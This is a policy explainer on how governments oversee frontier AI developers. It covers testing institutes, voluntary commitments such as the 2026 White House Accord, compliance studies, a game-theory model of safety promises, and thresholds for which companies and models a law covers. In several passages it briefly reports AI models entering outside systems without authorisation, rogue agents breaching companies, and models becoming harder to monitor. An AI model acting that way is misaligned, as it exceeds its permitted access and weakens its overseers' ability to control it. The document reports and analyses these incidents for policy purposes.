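# How regulators can oversee frontier AI developers without stifling innovation

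## Why regulators and frontier AI developers depend on each other

Frontier AI oversight is the body of laws, agreements and institutions that public authorities use to supervise the few companies building the most capable AI models. Britain and the United States set up their testing institutes only in 2023, and California's law, the first American statute aimed at these companies, did not take effect until January 2026. Much of the system depends on cooperation, because regulators and developers each have things the other needs and cannot easily get elsewhere.

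A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering a legal question or operating a computer. The set of frontier models changes every few months. In November 2026, the new releases that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed in *AI #195* included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Because "most capable" is too vague for law, legal definitions rely on the amount of computation used in training, tested capability or the size of the developer. Executive Order 14409, for instance, applies to models whose hacking ability passes a threshold set through a classified benchmark. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, so a firm that only builds products on someone else's model doesn't qualify, however large it is. The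 American developers mentioned most often are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### The public bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models by agreement with their developers, often before release, but nobody in government or industry is legally required to act on its findings, as the AI policy publication Transformer pointed out in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its second name change, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Its current testing agreements still use the name CAISI.

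The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models before launch without regulatory powers of its own. But Transformer judged it the more influential of the two institutes within its own government, partly because it works with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The Office can demand documents and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine providers, but providers do not need the Commission's approval before putting a model on the market.

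American states have given oversight of AI developers to existing agencies with other duties. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from developers, and the state's attorney general can sue a large developer for violating Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), but neither can hold back a release.

### Who holds what

Developers control the models and their own test results, and they employ most of the people who understand either. They train released models to refuse many dangerous requests and add filters around them, so an official who asks the public version to break into a network mostly tests those safeguards. To find out what the model could do for someone who got past them, a tester needs a version without them, which ordinarily only the developer can supply. NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, in May 2026, that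 developers frequently give CAISI such versions. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Expertise is so scarce that the same people end up working for both regulators and developers. Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at CAISI, once led model alignment at OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on carrying out California's law, notes that one of its writers and advisers has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California Office of Emergency Services. A regulator that refused to hire from the industry or talk to it would have few people to learn from.

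Governments bring legal power, secret knowledge of threats and public authority. The legal power can be blunt, as when the Commerce Department used export controls in mid-2026 to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its evaluations had little influence on the decision. The gap in knowledge therefore exists within government as well as between government and industry, and officials with the power to stop a model may know much less about it than colleagues in the same department.

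Governments' secret knowledge matters because how dangerous a model is depends partly on facts about the outside world. A developer can measure whether its model writes a working attack on a piece of software, but it cannot easily know whether a hostile intelligence service already has that attack or which government systems are open to it. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and NIST says experts from other agencies take part.

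Regulators can bind competing developers to the same rule at the same time, whereas companies cannot easily write and enforce a common rule themselves. Without one, a developer that slows down alone loses ground to those that carry on. OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers keep comparable standards. In September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". Its complaint should be discounted a little, since a company that has just slowed down would naturally like its competitors to do the same, but the problem exists whether or not OpenAI is sincere. The problem may help explain why OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are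 reporting to the White House* (2026).

Regulators and frontier AI developers depend on each other, but developers have the advantage from day to day. A developer that loses patience with a voluntary arrangement can share less, and the regulator may never find out what is missing. The government can instead use its legal power, which gets attention but is a poor way to learn things, because a company that expects every disclosure to end in a ban has a strong reason to disclose as little as the law allows.

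There is also much that neither side knows. OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, made the same complaint to the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026): "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." Their agreement carries some weight because Purser and OpenAI want rather different rules. A duty to disclose will make developers share what they know, but somebody has to do new research to explain what developers don't understand themselves.

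### The timing problem

Rules for a new technology can come too early or too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

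Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which lawmakers may entrench ineffective policies if they respond early or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait.

A law written too early can require tests that soon become outdated. Evaluators used to check a model's final answer. Many models now run as agents, which plan and carry out long series of steps without a person prompting each one. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. If a legislature had written final-answer tests into law in 2023, developers would now be passing a test that overlooks much of what their products do.

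Regulation has already come too late in at least one case. In 2026, models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and there was no federal statute on frontier AI to make their developers report it.

California's SB 53 puts gathering evidence first. Developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies get the means to check their claims. This eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because somebody must still decide at the outset which companies the law covers, how detailed a safety framework (a developer's written policy on dangerous capabilities) has to be, and how to sort incident reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect these opening choices to shape how California manages risk for years, which is a milder form of the lock-in that Collingridge described.

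A recent UK AISI test illustrates how quickly frontier models can outpace the tests that public institutes build for them. In December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyberattack test so far, which simulates the network of a fictional company with sensitive research to protect. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, without human help, the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' report *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The network had no human defenders and the model ran without its usual safeguards, so the result does not show that an ordinary customer could steal from a well-defended company. UK AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because it suspects that the model can do more than it observed, and it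 now needs a harder test.

Product cycles suggest the same thing. Federal officials delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, and by November the company had reached GPT-6.2, though version numbers are partly marketing.

Legislation moves more slowly than AI development. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits in Illinois begin in 2028, according to a survey of American frontier AI rules by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. If developers keep releasing models at their 2026 pace, the first auditors in Illinois will examine models several versions newer than any the state's legislators had in mind. This is an argument for laws that leave technical details to something easier to revise than a statute. It is a weaker argument for having no law, since waiting to legislate does not slow the release of new models.

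### Four tests of an arrangement

Every arrangement between regulators and developers involves trade-offs among safety, speed, candour between the parties and accountability to the public. An arrangement can do very well on one of these and badly on the rest, so it helps to assess all four together.

Safety gained is the harm that an arrangement prevents, which is hard to measure because that harm never happens. The number of evaluations, such as CAISI's 40, is a poor substitute because it only shows activity. A better sign is whether outside testers find faults before a model is released. UK AISI does better by that measure. Transformer observed that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The comparison may be a little unfair to CAISI, because some of its work is classified.

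Lost speed includes delay, expense and useful models that are never released. A month's delay has some benefit if the developer uses it to fix a safeguard, but none if the model is only waiting because an agency has too few testers. Burdens that fall only on careful companies do the most damage because they reward carelessness. A common standard can therefore reduce the disadvantage of being careful, even though it adds to every company's paperwork. President Trump gives great weight to avoiding lost speed. He regards the industry as critical to global competition and has bristled at anything that might hinder it.

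Candour means that developers are willing to report bad news and officials are willing to share what they know about threats. Either side becomes less candid when it expects the other to use the information against it. The independent evaluation firms that OpenAI and Anthropic promote are in a particularly weak position here, because the companies can limit their access or stop using them, as the Associated Press noted.

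Accountability to the public means that outsiders can judge what regulators and companies did. It is fairly strong in car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the standards. In frontier AI it has been getting weaker, at least in Washington. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models but did not release the text, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

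The sharpest conflict is between developers' candour with testers and public accountability. Developers are more willing to give a model without safeguards to a discreet tester than to one that publishes everything, and some findings would show attackers what to do. But if outsiders can't read the results, they can't tell whether the model had no problems or the tester was too timid to report them. Keeping attack methods secret is much easier to justify than concealing whether a model passed or what rules officials tested it under. The August framework contains such rules, so the silence about it is hard to justify by the need for candour alone.

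### From the 2023 commitments to late 2026

The present arrangements developed piece by piece. In July 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on safe, secure and transparent development. The US AI Safety Institute was created that November and signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In June 2025 it became CAISI, with a remit more focused on competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI later renegotiated the agreements to fit the new administration's priorities and in May 2026 added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In Europe the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply in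 August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The federal testing framework of August 2026 came weeks after rogue agents had breached companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. In September the heads of the largest developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on internal controls and outside audits. Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to recommend a federal response, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In early December 2026 federal oversight of frontier developers still rested mainly on voluntary promises, while several states had binding laws. Democrats were preparing to take control of Congress, and there was no agreement yet on whether federal rules should displace the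 state ones.

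## Choosing how far to rely on voluntary commitments

Policymakers have to decide which duties to write into law and which to leave to AI companies' promises. There are several options in between, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on how well these companies keep their promises.

### From self-regulation to direct command

Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules and police themselves, as when a developer publishes a safety framework that no law requires. Under co-regulation, public authorities set the aims and companies help to write or apply the detailed rules, as with the code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. Under direct command, which leaves companies the least choice, the state specifies what a company must do, or what result it must achieve, and punishes failure. An example would be a ban on releasing any model that has not passed a named government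 test.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described a further option in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They argued that a regulator can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts or when the results appear. A rule about actions might require a factory to fit a certain filter, and a rule about results might cap its emissions. Management-based regulation applies to planning, and requires the firm to study its own hazards, design controls for them and document what it does. Food safety law often requires each processor to identify where contamination could enter its production line and set controls at those points. Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach best suited to industries in which firms differ too much for one prescribed method and the regulator cannot easily measure the harm. Frontier AI fits both conditions. An inspector cannot measure the chance that a model will help somebody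 build a biological weapon as directly as a factory's emissions.

California's SB 53 is largely management-based. Large developers must publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The weakness is that a company facing fines for breaking its own plan has a reason to promise very little.

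Companies were already promising little. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are strict for a young industry, but a company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so immature science can't fully explain the low scores. Most of the companies also use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken its commitment.

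### Responsive regulation

A regulator can change its approach over time. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that it should begin gently and become tougher only when a company gives it cause. They drew the regulator's options as a pyramid with persuasion at the broad base, and most cases should end near that level. An official first explains the problem, assumes that the company wants to fix it and offers help. If the company stalls, the official sends a formal warning. If it still refuses, it faces a civil fine, then criminal prosecution, then suspension and finally permanent loss of its licence. The regulator moves up a step whenever the company fails to cooperate and back down when it cooperates.

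The argument rests on companies' mixed motives. Some managers want to do the right thing, some obey only when it is in their interest, and many could go either way depending on how officials treat them. Punishing first makes willing companies resentful and secretive, but relying only on persuasion lets cynical companies exploit the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite applied the same reasoning to whole industries. The state first offers self-regulation. If that fails, it requires each company to write rules that the state approves and enforces, and if that fails too, it imposes its own rules. They also wanted public-interest groups to see the regulator's information, so that officials and companies could not quietly become too close.

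The pyramid needs steps between persuasion and the harshest penalty, because a regulator whose only penalty is ruinous will rarely use it, and companies know this. The American federal government is close to that position on frontier AI. It can talk to developers or block a model outright, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but it has no frontier AI statute that provides for moderate fines. UK AISI can only persuade. The European Commission comes closest to having a complete pyramid because it can investigate and fine.

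Gradual escalation is also harder to apply to frontier AI. It works only if the first offences are survivable, and Stelling and colleagues warn that some AI harms could be irreversible. The regulator must also notice when a company stops cooperating, which it may fail to do. For the gravest risks, it therefore makes sense to start with compulsory reporting rather than voluntary commitments, and to use persuasion over how a company fixes the problems it reports.

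### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made commitments to the Biden White House, did not sign. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

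The text of the Accord fills a single page and commits each company to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
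3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This arrangement closely resembles management-based regulation, but without a regulator. According to the National Law Review, the Accord imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It also does not require companies to publish their audit reports, define who qualifies as an independent auditor, or specify what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. A company could keep a faulty model in service for months while working on the fault and still claim to be honouring the Accord.

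The original text also had no deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House and the companies agreed to some on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before the standards they are supposed to check are ready. In early December neither deadline had passed, so there was no record of compliance to judge.

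A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can come to shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed, and that a government may be able to prosecute a broken public promise as deception. Antitrust law can also make cooperation harder. Plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and the firm thinks the promised meetings on standards may raise similar antitrust concerns.

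### How companies kept earlier promises

The most thorough study of compliance covers the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House starting in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments, and applied them to all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

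The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI all scored 37%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

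| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find faults) | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

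Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, one with no marks for Palantir and one with full marks. The top score in the table overstates compliance because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

The scores measure disclosure, so a company may have done more than it published. That matters most for the security of weights, where a detailed public account could help a thief. Still, each security indicator had at least one company that met it publicly, so the others could probably have disclosed something. A high score also doesn't prove that the commitment changed what the company did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first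 group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic publicly showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and both shared it through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

The promises that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework and choose its own thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below those thresholds, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

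The twenty companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025). In November 2025 eight of them, including three Chinese companies, still had none, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). An undated list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also shows no framework for France's Mistral AI. Even when companies have published frameworks, it often remains unclear whether they follow them, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

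In February 2026, Anthropic, whose framework had scored highest, dropped its best-known promise, which was to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies more on disclosure, through Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

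Anthropic made the change openly, and the Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach if they publish their reasons. But a pledge to pause matters most when a company would lose the most by pausing, as in a close race. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Still, OpenAI paused in September 2026 without a federal statute forcing it to.

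### A game with two developers

A simple game shows how competition can lead two developers to break a promise they both want to keep. Developers A and B are about to release rival models, and each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to install a safeguard that costs money and delays the release. The table gives each developer's profit in hundreds of millions of dollars, using invented numbers.

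| | B installs | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A installs | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 7 |
| A skips | A gets 7, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If two developers both skip a safeguard, they save its cost but lose more through accidents and public distrust. If only one skips it, that developer takes customers from the careful one but also gets most of the blame when something goes wrong.

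Both do best when both install. A will install if it is certain that B will, because 8 is better than 7, and skip if it is certain that B will skip, because 4 is better than 2. Otherwise, A's choice depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to B installing. Installing gives A an average of 8*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 6*q*. Skipping gives it 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 3*q*. Installing is better only if *q* is greater than two-thirds. A developer that thinks its competitor is 60% likely to install a safeguard will therefore skip it, even though it would have installed it if it trusted the competitor to do the same.

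The problem gets worse with more competitors. Each signatory of the Accord has five others to consider. If each is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the rest, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That is again too low if a single careless competitor can do as much damage as B does in the table.

Suppose a law gives any developer that skips a one-in-five chance of a $500 million fine. The expected penalty is $100 million, or 1 in the table's units, so skipping earns 3 + 3*q* and the trust required falls from two-thirds to one-third. If the expected penalty is above 2, A installs whatever it expects B to do. Both developers then earn 8 instead of risking 4, so a company can sincerely ask for a law under which it could be fined. But the penalty must be large enough to matter. Even if it were certain, a $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation under SB 53, would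 lower the required trust only from 66.7% to 66.3%.

The result changes if being first is worth more, so that a developer that skips alone earns 11 instead of 7. Skipping is then the better choice whatever the other does, and trust will not help, though an expected penalty above 3 still would. Much of the disagreement about voluntary commitments is about which version is closer to the real industry. In the first version, outside audits could partly substitute for a law by giving each developer good reason to trust the others. But competitors cannot be reassured by an audit report they never see, so the Accord is weaker because it does not address publication, even if the first version is accurate.

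The prospect of legislation can have some of the effect of an actual law if companies find it credible. The Accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. That threat is weak coming from a president who has resisted new AI safety rules, but it is stronger now that Democrats are about to take control of Congress.

### When promises are enough

Companies can agree to voluntary commitments quickly. Six accepted the Accord's four layers at one White House meeting, while Illinois's compulsory audits do not begin until 2028. But carrying out the commitments takes longer. The Accord went more than two months without dates, and at the end of 2024 the 2023 signatories could publicly account for only about half of their commitments.

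Flexibility is a better argument for voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than minimising legal risk and use one approach across several countries. But a company can use the same freedom to weaken its promises, as Anthropic did. A management-based law keeps much of the flexibility because it requires only that a company have and follow a plan, and lets the company choose its methods.

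Developers may also be more candid with a body that cannot punish them. CAISI gained access to models without safeguards through voluntary agreements, which is good evidence for this. Yet the 2023 results suggest that a general promise to share information achieves little until somebody negotiates a specific agreement. A law can also protect candour by keeping sensitive reports confidential or by treating companies that report their own mistakes more leniently than those that hide them.

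Those testing agreements also gave the government access without having to wait for Congress, which is probably their biggest practical advantage. But developers can withdraw that access, and the least cooperative may be the ones that most need testing. The agreements are a good way to start testing before a statute exists, but regulators still need the legal power to require it.

Japan's AI promotion act of 2025 calls on businesses to cooperate with government policy and allows the government to investigate harmful uses of AI and issue guidance, but it sets no fines for companies that do not comply. The act therefore includes the persuasion at the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid without the penalties at the top. This may work reasonably well where companies value good relations with ministries. Japan's experience is weak evidence that it would work in the United States, because most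 frontier developers are American and Japan has not had to restrain them.

Regulators can most safely leave a duty voluntary when companies have their own reasons to perform it, such as describing what their models can do, or when nobody yet knows how to specify it. Relying on promises is riskier for securing model weights, testing for dangerous capabilities and pausing when safeguards fail, because a developer can gain by neglecting these duties and outsiders may not notice. The signs that promises are no longer enough for these duties are fairly easy to spot: companies miss deadlines without explanation, rewrite commitments to depend on what competitors do, or announce that they have passed audits that nobody else can read.

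## Deciding which developers and models to cover

The first way to protect innovation is to limit which companies a law covers, before deciding how strict its duties should be, because a start-up spends nothing complying with a rule that doesn't apply to it. Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, had a wide scope. It regulated uses of AI, and would have required impact assessments from companies that used AI in decisions affecting access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so a law confined to those firms would spare nearly every other company.

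In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature calls for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A narrow scope assumes that the worst dangers will come from a few rich companies, at least for now.

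### The thresholds in use

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Act presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Providers can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the threshold or they expect it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Lighter duties start at a much lower level of compute, and the Commission uses 10²³ operations as a guide.

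California's law applies to "frontier developers", those that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue can come from any business, so a small laboratory controlled by a large retailer would count as large. Smaller frontier developers still have a few duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

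Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, proposes covering companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Anthropic later sent members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. The draft is private, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes these thresholds to the framework, so the bill's may differ.

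Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instead covers models based on their hacking ability. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of that ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Money, compute, and skill in biology or chemistry don't affect whether a model is covered. Because the testing is voluntary, crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige a developer to do anything.

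### A worked example

A common rule of thumb is that training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and a token is a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct its mistakes. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, so the formula counts only those active parameters.

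One of the Commission's examples fits the rule. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the Commission gives 7.5 × 10²² operations. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens, then by 6, gives the same figure.

Now take two hypothetical frontier models:

- The larger has 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens: 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.
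- The smaller has 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens: 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Suppose either an established company or a start-up could train each model, and the developer has no other large model. The established company earns $2 billion a year from AI and spends $1.5 billion on AI research. The start-up earns $100 million and spends $800 million. The last column applies a sample test from Ball and Ramakrishnan that covers any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research.

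| Model and developer | EU systemic-risk rules | California | Anthropic's proposal | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, established company | Yes | Yes, full duties | Yes | Yes |
| Larger model, start-up | Yes | Yes, lighter duties | No | No |
| Smaller model, established company | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller model, start-up | Yes | No | No | No |

The table has no column for Executive Order 14409 because we can't tell from these numbers whether either model would qualify. The smaller model might qualify and the larger one might not, if the smaller model's developer had concentrated on hacking skills.

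In California, revenue matters only for the larger model, where it changes the developer's duties but does not remove them. Under Anthropic's proposal, coverage of both models depends on the developer's revenue and spending. If investors let the start-up raise its research spending to $1.1 billion, Anthropic's test would cover it even if its revenue stayed at $100 million. The main reason to count spending as well as revenue is that an AI company can train a very capable model long before it has much to sell.

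Small choices can also move a model across a threshold. If the developer of the larger model cut its data to 33 trillion tokens, the formula would give 9.9 × 10²⁵, just below California's threshold. But the formula covers only the initial training, and California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that this later training took 10 to 20% of the total compute. Even at 10%, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, so California's law would still cover the model.

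### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a company's characteristics should be the main trigger for legal coverage. American law already treats banks and insurers largely this way, basing their duties on features of the firm such as its size. Drug regulation starts from the individual product, which suits a pill that changes little after it leaves the factory. A frontier developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing what it sells and a failure in its internal processes can quickly make a safe product dangerous.

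Some risks come from how a developer operates rather than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine models that are safer when used separately. Rules that are triggered by one model's properties and written around them can miss all of these risks. Rules that apply to the company as a whole also reduce arguments about whether an updated model counts as "new", because the developer can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running.

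Companies could try to avoid coverage by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be conspicuous in such a small industry. Their argument is fairly persuasive, and California's affiliate rule already combines the revenue of related companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal works less well for dangerous models from companies that spend little. If the ability to help build a biological weapon spread to cheap models, a $1 billion spending threshold would miss most of the developers that mattered. They admit that they have no very good answer to this. They argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight, and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

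The sample wording also reintroduces some of the vagueness it is meant to avoid. It counts spending on models intended to match or surpass "typical human cognition" across many tasks. A company with a large research budget could dispute for months which projects have that aim, and outsiders would struggle to check.

California's law already combines criteria based on models and companies. A developer is covered because of a model it trains, its revenue determines how much of the law applies, and many of the duties concern how the company is run. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this kind of hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step. It is probably better than an intermediate step, because a modest compute threshold exempts companies that spend heavily on AI without training models near the frontier.

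### How thresholds fail

Compute was an attractive test for coverage because, as Caputo (2025) explained in a working paper, regulators could track the resources needed for large training runs and roughly predict what the resulting models could do. As training changes, compute becomes harder to track and less useful for predicting what models can do.

A fixed compute threshold becomes too broad as computation gets cheaper. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model with 10²⁵ operations at tens of millions of euros, and said only a handful of companies made systemic-risk models. As that cost falls, universities and ordinary software firms could cross the threshold without being near the frontier. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of the same "scope creep" in California,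 although the revenue test would exempt most newcomers from the heavier duties. A regulator will see the problem when its list of covered developers grows much faster than the list of companies considered leaders.

Better training methods have the opposite effect, because a developer can get the same capability from fewer operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that California's threshold would miss DeepSeek's then-latest models, though CAISI had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than comparable American ones. A model that is easy to hijack isn't necessarily capable of causing a catastrophe, so this does not prove that the threshold was too high. A serious incident involving an uncovered model, or a government test showing that such a model matches covered ones at dangerous tasks, would be much stronger evidence.

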